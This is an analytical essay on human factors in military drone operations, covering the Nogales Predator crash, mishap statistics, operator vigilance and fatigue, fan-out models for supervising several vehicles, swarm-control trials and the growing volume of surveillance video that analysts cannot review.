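Early press coverage blamed the pilot. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, cited preliminary information from the NTSB in reporting that "operator error" had caused the crash. In its final statement of probable cause, the Board cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The contributing factors it listed were the repeated lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and weak supervision by Customs and Border Protection.

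The lock-ups had become routine. The Board's accident brief reports 16 since 12 December 2005, about one every eight days, and the Board's letter reports nine in the three months before the crash. Staff usually cleared them by turning the power off and on again. Tests after the accident did not reproduce the problem.

Carrigan and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed the same accident with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: the operator's acts, the conditions that made them likely, the supervision, and the organisation. They thought the pilot's errors probably resulted from faulty design and poor management. Their main proposed remedy was a warning and a lockout that would prevent a transfer of control while the levers were in different positions.

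Carrigan and colleagues criticised the NTSB for concentrating on the immediate causes. This is fair to the Board's short statement of probable cause but not to its letter, which recommended first that the system be modified so that crews could not shut down the engine by accident, and second that the warnings be improved. Carrigan and colleagues also thought the Board had missed the need for a proper reliability analysis, but the Board complained in the letter that Customs and Border Protection had never required General Atomics to make a comprehensive safety assessment. Both therefore recommended much the same repairs, and they differed mostly over which failure to put first.

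Carrigan and colleagues correctly identified what they called a single-point failure in the backup system. The aircraft could relight its engine automatically only while the backup satellite link was working, but it turned that link off when the engine lost power. Even with the link on, the automatic relight would have failed for lack of fuel, because the fuel valve was closed and the aircraft had no program for opening it without a command from the ground.

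General Atomics later changed the software and hardware to prevent accidental shutdowns. In 2012 Concannon, who worked for the company, and Worrells surveyed crew members who flew its drones in American airspace. Of the 39 who gave usable replies, 34 agreed that their aircraft had safeguards against accidental shutdown. Only 24 agreed that the audible warnings were adequate, and 21 disagreed that modern human-factors engineering had gone into the controls. The sample was small and self-selected, but many of these crew members, who flew the system every week, still thought poorly of the console six years after the crash.

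### What the accident statistics count

The broadest early study is *U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps* (2005), by Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable. It covered 221 mishaps in the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps over the ten years to 2003, and classified them with the same system that Carrigan and colleagues applied to the Nogales crash. It found that human factors were among the causes of 68 per cent of the mishaps. The mishap rates per 100,000 flying hours were 334 for the Pioneer, 55 for the Hunter and 32 for the Predator.

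Other analysts attributed very different shares of accidents to human error. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) compared several reviews and found that the Defense Science Board had put the figure for drone mishaps at only 17 per cent. Some reviews counted only the most expensive accidents, while others included minor ones. The percentages also depend on how reviewers classify an accident like Nogales, which could count as equipment failure because the console froze or as human error because the pilot skipped a checklist.

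Nullmeyer and colleagues tried to get a clearer answer by studying one type of aircraft, the Predator, in detail. They examined all 30 of the Air Force's most serious Predator mishaps, each of which cost more than $1 million, from the aircraft's entry into service in 1995 to the end of September 2006. They used the findings of the official investigations and a safety database that rated every human factor from "present but not a factor" to "causal". They compared the first 15 mishaps with the 15 that occurred from October 2003 onward.

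Investigators blamed equipment for nine of the first 15 mishaps and operators for six. Of the later 15, they blamed operators for 12, maintenance staff for two and equipment for one. The 12 operator mishaps are the source of the often-quoted 80 per cent, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as 11. The equipment's interface was also a cause or major contributor in nearly half of the later mishaps. The factors cited most often across all 30 included poor written procedures and "channelized attention", which means concentrating on one thing and missing others. Autopilot modes and changes to stored waypoints came up frequently in mishaps on the way to the target area or over it.

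The accident rates suggest that operator mishaps rose from six in 15 to 12 in 15 because equipment failures became much rarer, not because crews got worse. Serious mishaps fell from 23 per 100,000 flying hours in the earlier period to less than 11 in the later one. Forty per cent of 23 and 80 per cent of 11 are both about nine, so crews were making serious errors at much the same rate in both periods. This is a rough estimate because each group contains only 15 mishaps.

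Richardson examined a database of remotely piloted aircraft accidents from 2008 to 2019 and found that technical failures had still caused the most accidents, but expected the share due to human factors to grow as the technology matured. That share should grow wherever the machinery improves faster than the way people work with it.

By about 2013, the Air Force's Predators had averaged 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flying hours over their lifetime, and its Reapers 4.58. The Air Force as a whole had averaged slightly under two serious mishaps per 100,000 hours for a decade or more. The Reaper's rate covers its early career, when most new aircraft have more accidents, and is too old to describe the 2026 fleet. Mishap rates also exclude aircraft shot down by an enemy, so they don't count the Reapers lost that way over Yemen and Iran.

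### When the console makes the error easy

"Human error" can mean that somebody did the wrong thing, or that the person was the part of the system that most needed correcting. The Nogales pilot clearly made an error in the first sense. He had a checklist but did not use it, and crews had dealt with earlier lock-ups without losing an aircraft.

In July 2004 a Coast Guard crew flying the Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, cut off the fuel in the same way when switching consoles, but restarted the engine. Two crews in different organisations made the same unusual mistake within two years, so the lever is a better explanation than either pilot's character. The lever also left very little margin for error, because forgetting to move it once was enough to stop the only engine.

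The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* article, by contrast, holds that leaders can correct human error by enforcing training and standards. The Nogales crash partly supports this, since the instructor recognised the problem soon after he walked in and would probably have prevented it had he been in the room. But training has to work for every pilot on every flight, including pilots who are tired or in a hurry, while a lockout has to work only when the levers disagree. For a mistake this easy to describe and detect, changing the console is the better first remedy, and training is more useful for failures that no designer foresaw.

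### When the lost-link plan fails

Crews and managers rely heavily on the lost-link plan. Carrigan and colleagues thought the plan was one reason nobody had treated the console lock-ups as urgent. The NTSB found that the people responsible for the Nogales aircraft had taken too little care over its plan. A contractor chose the waypoints using a satellite-image website, where some pictures were up to three years old, and Customs and Border Protection checked them on the same site. Neither checked in any other way that the route avoided populated areas.

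Pilots did not know which way the aircraft would first turn if the link failed. At least one did not realise that he had to raise the stored altitude as the flight moved away from the airfield. Customs and Border Protection had changed some of the lost-link plans without sending the new versions to air traffic control. An aircraft following one of these plans could not land by itself, so if nobody restored contact, it would fly the planned loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it.

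These were planning mistakes that crews could learn to avoid. In the 2012 survey, every crew member who answered the question agreed that their lost-link routes now limited the danger to people on the ground.

In September 2009 an Air Force crew lost control of an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and the failsafe that should have brought the aircraft back did not work. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so the Air Force sent a fighter, whose crew shot the drone down over a remote part of northern Afghanistan.

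The aircraft at Nogales started its plan correctly but had no engine power to complete it. The Reaper of 2009 did not follow its plan, even though it had power. Its crew knew they had lost control and could see where it was heading, but they had no way to correct the problem short of destroying the aircraft.

### Automatic take-off and landing

Landing was one of the Predator's weak points. Nullmeyer and colleagues found that in most of the serious landing accidents, the aircraft bounced and broke its landing gear and camera turret. They listed the delay in the controls, the narrow view and the software between station and aircraft as threats to every landing. Some pilots overcorrected and pitched the aircraft up and down, and others continued a poor approach when they should have climbed away and tried again. All the serious landing accidents happened in the last three years of the study,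 when the Air Force was more than doubling its number of crews.

Landing by hand also depends on a single camera view. In November 2006, another of the border agency's new Predator Bs was returning after a console locked up. During the landing, a fault in the camera interface altered the picture, and the pilot steered the aircraft off the side of the runway.

The Army automated takeoff and landing earlier than the Air Force. Its small Shadow drone, in service from the early 2000s, took off from a catapult and landed itself, and the later Gray Eagle could do both from a runway. The Army could therefore assign soldiers who had never trained as pilots, while Air Force pilots continued to land Predators by hand. Comparing the two services' accident totals does not isolate the effect of automation, because their aircraft, missions and crews also differed.

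Automation has a clear advantage in the last seconds of a landing because the aircraft can correct its height and drift without the satellite delay, so the crew no longer has to be near the runway. By 2026, Air Force crews were landing Reapers through the satellite link, which reduces the need for a separate launch crew at each airfield and lets the aircraft operate from more places.

The operator still has to choose the runway, check the data in the plan, watch the approach and decide whether to call it off. Mistakes can shift to flight preparation. In December 1999 a Global Hawk landed itself at Edwards Air Force Base in California, then followed a stored instruction to taxi at 155 knots (287 kilometres an hour), which collapsed its nose gear. The planning software had produced the figure, and the people who prepared the flight had not caught it. People can also still send wrong commands.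 Concannon and Worrells cite an Army Shadow that was returning to land when somebody accidentally commanded its engine to shut off.

Satellite landing also limits what the pilot can do as a backup. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose the skill to take over, and a pilot who never lands by hand will lose it. But even a highly skilled pilot could do little here, because an aircraft touching down at 180 kilometres an hour travels 100 metres during a two-second delay. The pilot can order another attempt while the aircraft is still high enough, or send it to a field with a launch crew, but close to the ground the automatic system has to handle the problem itself.

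## How long one person can watch, and how many aircraft one person can supervise

An operator's attention can fail when too little or too much is happening. A crew watching a quiet village for hours may stop noticing small changes, and a pilot with three aircraft in trouble can deal with only one at a time. Automation contributes to both problems because it takes over the routine flying. The crew then has less to do, which becomes an argument for giving it more aircraft.

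Air traffic controllers also alternate between the two conditions. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) draw on first-hand experience in a control tower to describe orderly periods that give way to rapid peaks. They write that too little or too much mental arousal can impair a person's decisions and awareness. The paper proposes a way to monitor operators and reports no experiment, but psychologists have been measuring the effects of a long, quiet watch since the 1940s.

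### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols sometimes missed echoes that were visible on their screens, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a watch should last. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory version of the task and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A volunteer sat alone for two hours in front of a blank dial while a pointer moved round it one step a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and the volunteer had to press a key.

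The double jump was easy to see for anyone expecting it, but the volunteers missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline occurred within the first hour, which is early in a drone crew's shift.

Mackworth also found ways to reduce this decline. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept detecting jumps at close to their starting rate. A mid-session telephone call asking the volunteer to do even better also restored performance for a while. Tired eyes were probably not the main cause of the decline, since the call did not rest them.

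### Hits, misses and false alarms

Counting missed signals does not explain why people miss them. Suppose an operator has to report each minute of video that shows someone carrying a rifle. Reporting a minute is a hit if it shows a rifle and a false alarm if it does not. Not reporting it is a miss if it shows a rifle and a correct rejection if it does not.

An operator may start to miss more rifles because they have become harder to tell from shovels, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or the operator may tell them apart as well as before but want to be surer before speaking up, which is a shift in the threshold for reporting. The false alarms show which has happened. Researchers measure sensitivity with a quantity called *d′* ("d prime"):

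*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The following figures are invented for illustration:

| | Start of the watch | Later, with a stricter threshold | Later, with lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| *d′* | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

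The operator misses the same number of rifles in both of the later cases, but with the stricter threshold, false alarms also fall and *d′* does not change.

A stricter threshold can be a sensible response to experience. If only five minutes in 1,000 contain a rifle, the operator at the start of the watch reports four of the five and also raises about 100 false alarms. With the stricter threshold, the operator reports three of the five and raises about 30 false alarms. Whether 70 fewer false alarms justify one more missed rifle depends on the consequences of each error. A miss could get soldiers killed if the drone is protecting them, while a false alarm could start the process that ends in an attack on a farmer.

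A commander can lower the threshold for reporting by telling operators to report anything doubtful, but instructions will not restore lost sensitivity. That takes rest or a better picture. In *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979), Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with something they remembered. Watching drone video often involves both. The picture changes constantly, and an operator must remember that a motorcycle was parked somewhere to notice that it has gone.

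Psychologists disagree about how far such results apply outside the laboratory. Wohleber (2019) describes two of the positions in *Vigilance and Automation*. Peter Hancock attributes the decrement to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control. In his view, working environments need not resemble these displays. Joel Warm and his colleagues hold that automation makes the decrement more likely even with a well-designed display, because people then monitor what they used to control. Wohleber notes that a simulated drone-control task in which Warm took part did produce a decrement.

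Hancock's objection has some force for drone crews because, unlike Mackworth's solitary volunteers, they can talk to each other and move the camera. But crews also spend hours watching one place while the autopilot flies the aircraft in circles, and much of what they are waiting for may never happen. Warm's position seems to fit them better, although a crew that talks a lot may well lose vigilance more slowly than people did in the laboratory.

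### Tired crews

Crews that staff a combat line at night also work against their body clocks. In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (2006), Tvaryanas, Thompson and several colleagues reported that Predator crews' mood, alertness and performance on mental and flying tests declined over a shift.

Tvaryanas and other colleagues later surveyed Predator crews for *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers* (2008). About 40 per cent of the crew members said they had a moderate to high chance of falling asleep in the ground control station while operating an armed aircraft. This was their own estimate, and tired crews had a reason to make a staff shortage look serious. The result is still alarming, because the crews make every decision about the aircraft's weapons.

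Fatigue and the vigilance decrement are separate problems. A rested person can lose vigilance within half an hour, and a short break may restore it. Someone who has slept badly for a week starts the watch in a worse state, and a short break will not make up for the lost sleep. A unit with enough people can counter the decrement by rotating them, but it also needs shifts that let them sleep.

### Four hours with very little to do

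Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested what happens when automation does nearly all the work (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2012, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*). Thirty people each spent four hours supervising a group of simulated vehicles while software scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly. The system needed the person's input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition.

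On average, the participants spent almost half of the four hours distracted, for example by talking, eating or looking at something else. They became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on. But they tended to get faster at reacting to events generated by the system, perhaps because they were learning the task.

The participant with the best score paid attention most of the time. The runner-up scored only 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He regularly switched between the task and other things, but looked at the screen often enough to help the software when necessary. Distraction did not always lead to poor performance, at least in this game.

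The result applies better to supervising a flight than to watching video. In the experiment, the system produced events that required a response, so a person who looked back every few minutes could catch up. A sensor operator waiting for a man to leave a house may have 20 seconds to see him, with no prompt to look. Someone who looks away for a third of the time will miss about a third of such moments, and can see them later only if somebody replays the recording.

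The laboratory also tested alerts as a way to regain people's attention. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had each participant complete two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted for much of the time, but possibly unsuitable for those who could concentrate for long periods without them. An alarm set for the least attentive crew member could therefore interrupt the most attentive.

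### How many vehicles one person can manage

If an operator has nothing to do for 20 minutes at a time, an obvious response is to add vehicles. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a way to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle, a number they called fan-out.

The number of aircraft one person can supervise depends on two quantities, which Crandall (2009) defines. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can be expected to perform acceptably without the operator. Interaction time is how long, on average, the operator must spend with the vehicle to restore or maintain its performance.

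Suppose that each vehicle can manage alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's time. The operator helps vehicle A and leaves it. During A's four minutes alone, the operator can spend a minute each on B, C, D and E, and then A needs help again. One person can therefore keep five vehicles going. In general, the operator can fit as many other vehicles into one vehicle's neglect time as there are interaction times in it:

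Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 4 ÷ 1 + 1 = 5

Designers can raise the number of vehicles one person can supervise by making the vehicles more independent or by making each intervention shorter. Doubling the neglect time to eight minutes gives nine vehicles, and so does halving the interaction time to 30 seconds.

Fan-out depends on the task as much as on the vehicle. A Reaper on autopilot may need its pilot only now and then, which would allow a high fan-out for flying. But a sensor operator who has to watch one door through its camera cannot look away, so the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one, however well the aircraft flies itself. A claim that one person can "control" ten drones may therefore apply to flying them but not to watching their camera feeds.

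Even for flying, five vehicles is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes identical vehicles that need help one at a time and leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, each vehicle takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so three vehicles keep the operator busy 60 per cent of the time and four 80 per cent. A cautious manager would therefore stop at three.

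### Vehicles that have to wait

Cummings and Mitchell also corrected the formula for the time that vehicles spend waiting for help. A vehicle may have to queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs anything. They add these waits to the interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

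If each vehicle in the example waits one minute, the fan-out is 4 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 3. With three minutes of waiting, it falls to 4 ÷ (1 + 3) + 1 = 2.

The formula counts some time twice, because a minute that vehicle B spends queuing is also a minute the operator spends helping vehicle A. It therefore works better as a penalty for slow service than as a literal timetable. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a conservative upper limit on how many vehicles one person could control, not as a prediction.

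They measured the waits in a simulation with 12 participants, nine of whom had some piloting experience and none of whom had flown drones on operations. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking enemy air defences. There were two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and the other with 13. The participants were split into four groups of three, and each group had a different kind of help:

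- **Manual:** a table of times and targets.
- **Passive:** the same information on a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them.
- **Superactive:** the timeline, with a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out in the busier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help. The superactive system, at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, had the smallest reduction. These reductions would leave between one and three vehicles in the example of five.

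Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for most of the delay, 63 per cent in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. The total delay includes time spent on the interventions themselves. Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when aircraft were queuing for the operator's attention. Some participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a threat area. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these figures do not transfer directly to a real mission, but the difference between the two average waits is large.

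Unexpectedly, users of the active system became absorbed in following its suggestions for a better schedule, lost track of the aircraft, and then faced several difficult problems at once late in the session. When replanning was heavy, they did significantly worse on unnoticed problems than users of the superactive system. Each group had only three people, so one or two individuals could have produced this result. It is still plausible, because advice about future workload takes the operator's attention away from the present.

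*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a 2025 dissertation, calls the predictions of older fan-out models "overly optimistic". Its main criticism is that neglect time mixes the robot's ability with the operator's behaviour. An operator may leave a robot alone for ten minutes because it can cope for that long or because the operator has forgotten it. A researcher who records the ten minutes as neglect time will conclude that forgetful operators can manage more robots.

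### One pilot, several Predators

In the mid-2000s the Air Force tried to put the idea into practice with a multi-aircraft control station, which let one pilot fly up to four Predators, each with its own sensor operator. This reduced the number of people at the controls of four aircraft from eight to five. Only pilots were cut, because each camera still needed a person to steer it. In its 2009 long-term plan for unmanned aircraft, the Air Force counted on multi-aircraft control to reduce the number of pilots it needed.

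Multi-aircraft control suited aircraft that were travelling to an area or watching a quiet one. But a pilot who had to carry out a strike, avoid bad weather or deal with a fault could not safely fly three other aircraft as well. Other pilots had to be kept ready to take them over, which used up much of the saving. Multi-aircraft control did not become the normal way to fly the Predator or the Reaper. When the Air Force ran short of pilots in 2015, it cut flights instead of giving each pilot more aircraft.

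Two aircraft can need a pilot's undivided attention at once even when the pilot's average workload is manageable. Suppose that each of four aircraft needs its pilot's undivided attention 10 per cent of the time, at random. Together they need 40 per cent of the pilot's time on average, but at least two will need undivided attention at the same moment about 5 per cent of the time, or an hour and a quarter in every 24 hours. The real overlap could be larger, since bad weather or an attack on a convoy can affect several aircraft at once.

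One way around this is to have the aircraft coordinate more of the work among themselves. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pursued this in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). A commander would give a group of drones a goal, and the drones would divide up the searching and adjust the plan together. In tests in Arizona in 2018, six real drones and 24 simulated ones continued a mission after the testers cut their communications.

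CODE changed what the person had to supervise. A Predator pilot with four aircraft has to attend to each one, whereas the commander of a cooperating group handles only the problems that the group cannot solve. The commander's workload therefore depends less on the number of aircraft than on how many problems they refer back. But the tests mainly showed that the drones could cooperate. A commander who can direct 30 aircraft with a few instructions may still be unable to tell which of them has misidentified something.

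### One commander, a hundred robots

A later DARPA programme on offensive swarm tactics measured the person as well as the machines. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that one person can. Their evidence came from a November 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, where a single commander directed small flying drones and wheeled robots through a mock town to look for hidden information, enemies and an important target.

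The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the town as a model on a table. Most orders went to groups, not to individual robots. For example, the commander could point at a building and order a survey of its exterior, and software would choose suitable robots nearby and send them. The robots planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones. Much of the mission was planned beforehand, and the commander started the plan in stages.

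Sensors on the commander's body fed software that estimated workload every five seconds. The software combined estimates of mental effort, speech, hearing and physical effort with a modelled value for visual effort. A total of 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders reached that threshold repeatedly, but only in 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates, which at five seconds each is about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. Oregon State University (2024), where Adams works, quoted her as saying that the overloads lasted "just for a few minutes at a time" and that the commanders still completed their missions.

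This is good evidence that one trained person can keep a hundred robots busy, but weaker evidence that one person can oversee them. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. The visual part of the workload estimate came from an existing model instead of a measurement, although an operator with a hundred robots is probably most likely to run out of visual capacity. Other people changed batteries and looked after the drones on the ground.

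The robots also had an easy recognition task. Printed square codes, designed for cameras to read, stood in for enemies, bystanders and bombs. A drone that read a code could look up what it represented, so nobody had to interpret an ambiguous picture. The trials therefore tested how well one person can send robots to places and respond to their reports, but not how well that person can judge whether the reports are right, which takes much of the crew's effort on a Reaper mission.

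*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme that set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles in the same final exercise. A larger number of vehicles would add little on this point unless the robots also had to recognise things that were hard to identify.

### What happens as the group grows

Professional pilots did worse when they had to keep track of individual drones. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six of them to supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots saw a three-dimensional model of the site through a headset and could take manual control of any drone. The researchers tested what the pilots knew about the situation instead of asking how aware they felt.

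The pilots could supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to alerts. That can work well if the software reliably detects every problem, but the pilots would then depend on the alerts to find the mistakes they were there to catch. A carefully planned simulation with six pilots cannot establish a general limit, but the range is much closer to the early fan-out estimates than to the hundred robots at Fort Campbell, probably because the task required the pilots to know about particular drones.

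The size of a group can also change during a mission, as aircraft break down, run out of fuel or join from elsewhere. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues studied such changes in two online experiments with 34 people in all (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026). Participants watched seven-second clips of four to 24 coloured drones moving across a screen. One drone disappeared in each clip, and they had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

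Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Several participants found small reductions a relief, but people tended to rate their workload after one as equal to or higher than when the previous clip had shown the same number of drones, as though some of the earlier effort had stayed with them. Accuracy was lower after the group grew by eight drones than when it had already been that size, and higher after it shrank by eight. Hunt and colleagues therefore suggest enlarging a group in small steps and reducing it in large ones.

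That is reasonable advice for this kind of task, but seven seconds is a very short time to watch. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers acknowledge that software could usually detect a missing drone without human help. The findings are most useful as a warning about handovers, because an operator who suddenly receives a colleague's aircraft may perform worse than the final number of aircraft would suggest.

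Monitoring a drone may also be harder than monitoring a car. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 students and researchers monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone while other vehicles closed in on them. The participants reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone. The drone had 14 possible sources of danger at three heights, while the car had eight, all on one level, so the experiment does not show whether the extra heights or the larger number of hazards caused the difference.

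The same study tested a vest that vibrated on the side the danger was coming from. Participants reported better awareness with the vest than with screens alone, and no increase in workload, though their ratings may reflect confidence as well as knowledge. But a drone crew gets nearly all its information by sight, so a signal that uses another sense is worth trying, especially for warnings a pilot might miss among several screens.

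### Reapers that direct smaller drones

US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces, wants to make the Reaper a mobile control centre for small drones that search for targets or relay communications over a wide area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SOCOM Cuts Back on Skyraider, Wants 100 Small Drones* covers the plan, called Adaptive Airborne Enterprise, and the command's budget request for 2027.

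The command asked for $75.8 million for the Reaper, compared with $24.9 million in 2026. Nearly $48 million of that would pay for 93 drones of up to 25 kilograms, ten larger ones of up to 600 kilograms, 16 pods to carry drones, and five ground systems for people to work with them. In the previous year's budget, the command had planned to buy only 29 of the smaller drones. Portal Obronny, a Polish defence news site, reports that none of the money is for new Reapers and that $26.6 million would go on mission equipment, weapons and modifications.

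Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that it is unclear how many small drones the command wants to pair with each Reaper. The number of people supervising them is at least as important. If the Reaper's pilot and sensor operator also supervise the small drones, they will have to divide their attention between those drones and the Reaper's own camera. If a separate operator supervises them, the plan will extend what a Reaper can see without reducing the number of people it needs.

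Fan-out helps show how such a plan could fail. Suppose a small drone can search alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of attention. Under the simple formula, one person can manage 20. But when a drone finds a possible target, somebody needs to look at its video straight away, which may take ten minutes. If six drones are searching the same valley when a convoy enters it, several may find it at once. The operator will then have a queue of video to check just when the ground commander most wants an answer.

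## What happens when there is more video than analysts

Data overload occurs when material arrives faster than people can examine it, so someone or something has to choose what goes unseen. It affects a whole organisation, unlike the overload of a pilot with four aircraft in trouble, who may recover when the mission calms down or a colleague takes over. An organisation that receives 1,300 hours of video a day and can examine only 1,200 falls another 100 hours behind each day and has 3,000 unexamined hours after a month, even if none of its analysts ever feels rushed.

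Whether an organisation is overloaded also depends on its deadlines. *Data Flood* (2014), a report for the US Navy by the research organisation RAND, defined a "tipping point" at which analysts can no longer complete a minimum number of tasks in the time allowed. RAND expected the Navy to reach that point as soon as 2016. A warning about a roadside bomb is useless once the convoy has passed, while a study of who visits a house can wait a month. The same analysts may therefore keep up with the warnings but fall far behind on the studies.

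### How much video the aircraft produce

Air Force drones filmed about 24 years' worth of video over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, nearly three times as much as in 2007 (Drew, 2010, *Military Is Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*). That equals 24 cameras running day and night all year. Defense Industry Daily reported 39 combat lines over the two countries. The figures are compatible if the Air Force added lines during the year and the cameras did not film all the time.

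Later counts of video hours also roughly match the number of aircraft in the air. In April 2012 Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, said that its drones and crewed spy planes recorded nearly 50 days' worth of video every 24 hours, according to an article reposted by the blog The Dragon's Tales (2015). That is about 1,200 hours a day, or nearly 50 cameras running continuously. In *Flexibility Versus Expertise*, Air Force major Hollock (2017) put the figure at more than 30,000 hours a month, or about 41 cameras.

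James also expressed the volume of data as years of video. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying that two new surveillance systems, Gorgon Stare and Blue Devil, generated 53 terabytes of data a day, or "12 years of video", and that all the Air Force's high-definition systems together generated six petabytes a day, or "80 years". These figures cannot be actual filming time, because filming 80 years of video in a day would take more than 29,000 cameras. James must have been converting data into an equivalent amount of ordinary video, but the two conversions are inconsistent, since the first allows about half a gigabyte for an hour of video and the second more than eight. At the first rate, six petabytes would be about 1,360 years of video.

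His speech of April 2012 gave a much smaller total, 1.3 terabytes a day for everything the Air Force's intelligence agency gathered. The difference is probably that the smaller figure counts data that reached the agency and the larger ones count data the cameras generated. Terabytes help in planning storage and transmission, but hours of video are a better guide to whether analysts can keep up.

Drew also quoted James's predecessor, David Deptula, as saying that the Air Force could soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". RAND's Navy study dates the remark to 2012, but the article it cites appeared in January 2010. So Deptula was making a forecast before the Reaper carried the cameras he was worried about. *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (Air Force Magazine, July 2012) said events were proving him right, although its charts of future video were still mostly projections.

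### A narrow view or a wide one

An ordinary drone camera gives a "soda straw" view of an area the size of a building or two, as SatNews (2011) described it. The Gorgon Stare system combines nine cameras to show a small town. The Reaper began to carry it in spring 2011, according to the military technology publisher AFCEA. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first version covered a square with four-kilometre sides and the second a square with ten-kilometre sides.

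The wide-area picture is coarser and updates less often. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), RAND gives Gorgon Stare's rate as two frames a second, compared with 30 for the ordinary camera. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels about half a metre between the ordinary camera's frames, but more than eight metres between Gorgon Stare's. In heavy traffic, an analyst could easily confuse it with another car.

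The camera planned for the second version had 1.8 billion pixels to cover 100 square kilometres. If spread evenly, each pixel would cover a patch of ground about 24 centimetres across, and a person seen from above would be two or three pixels wide. The same person would be about nine pixels wide in the picture from a high-definition camera zoomed in on a strip 105 metres wide. The wide picture can show a car leaving a compound, but it is poorly suited to identifying the people inside.

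Analysts in the United States also could not see the whole wide picture live. Sending it took too much bandwidth, and no screen could display it at full resolution. The system sent about ten windows cut from the picture, each roughly equivalent to an ordinary camera view. If each window covered a square 100 metres on a side, ten would show less than 1 per cent of the area that the first version filmed.

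Gorgon Stare's wide camera produced far more unwatched video than earlier cameras, but its recordings let analysts go back and check some of the events they missed. An ordinary camera leaves no record of anything outside its frame. With a wide recording, an analyst can start from an explosion and trace the bomber's car back to the house it came from.

### Watching live and searching later

In 2010, according to Drew, analysts watched every second of the drone video live but had gone back to only a small fraction of the recordings. RAND wrote in 2012 that the Air Force could still have someone watch all its incoming video. So the overload in those years was mainly in the recordings and the wide-area pictures. Both accounts relied heavily on Air Force personnel, though, and analysts watching live video could still miss things.

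Analysts have to watch live to warn a convoy in time, but they can pause, rewind or speed up a recording. At four times normal speed, an eight-hour flight takes two hours to review, but a man who crosses a courtyard in 20 seconds is visible for only five. Recordings also help show that something did not happen. Analysts' reports mostly describe events, so somebody who wants to know whether a road stayed empty all week may need the video.

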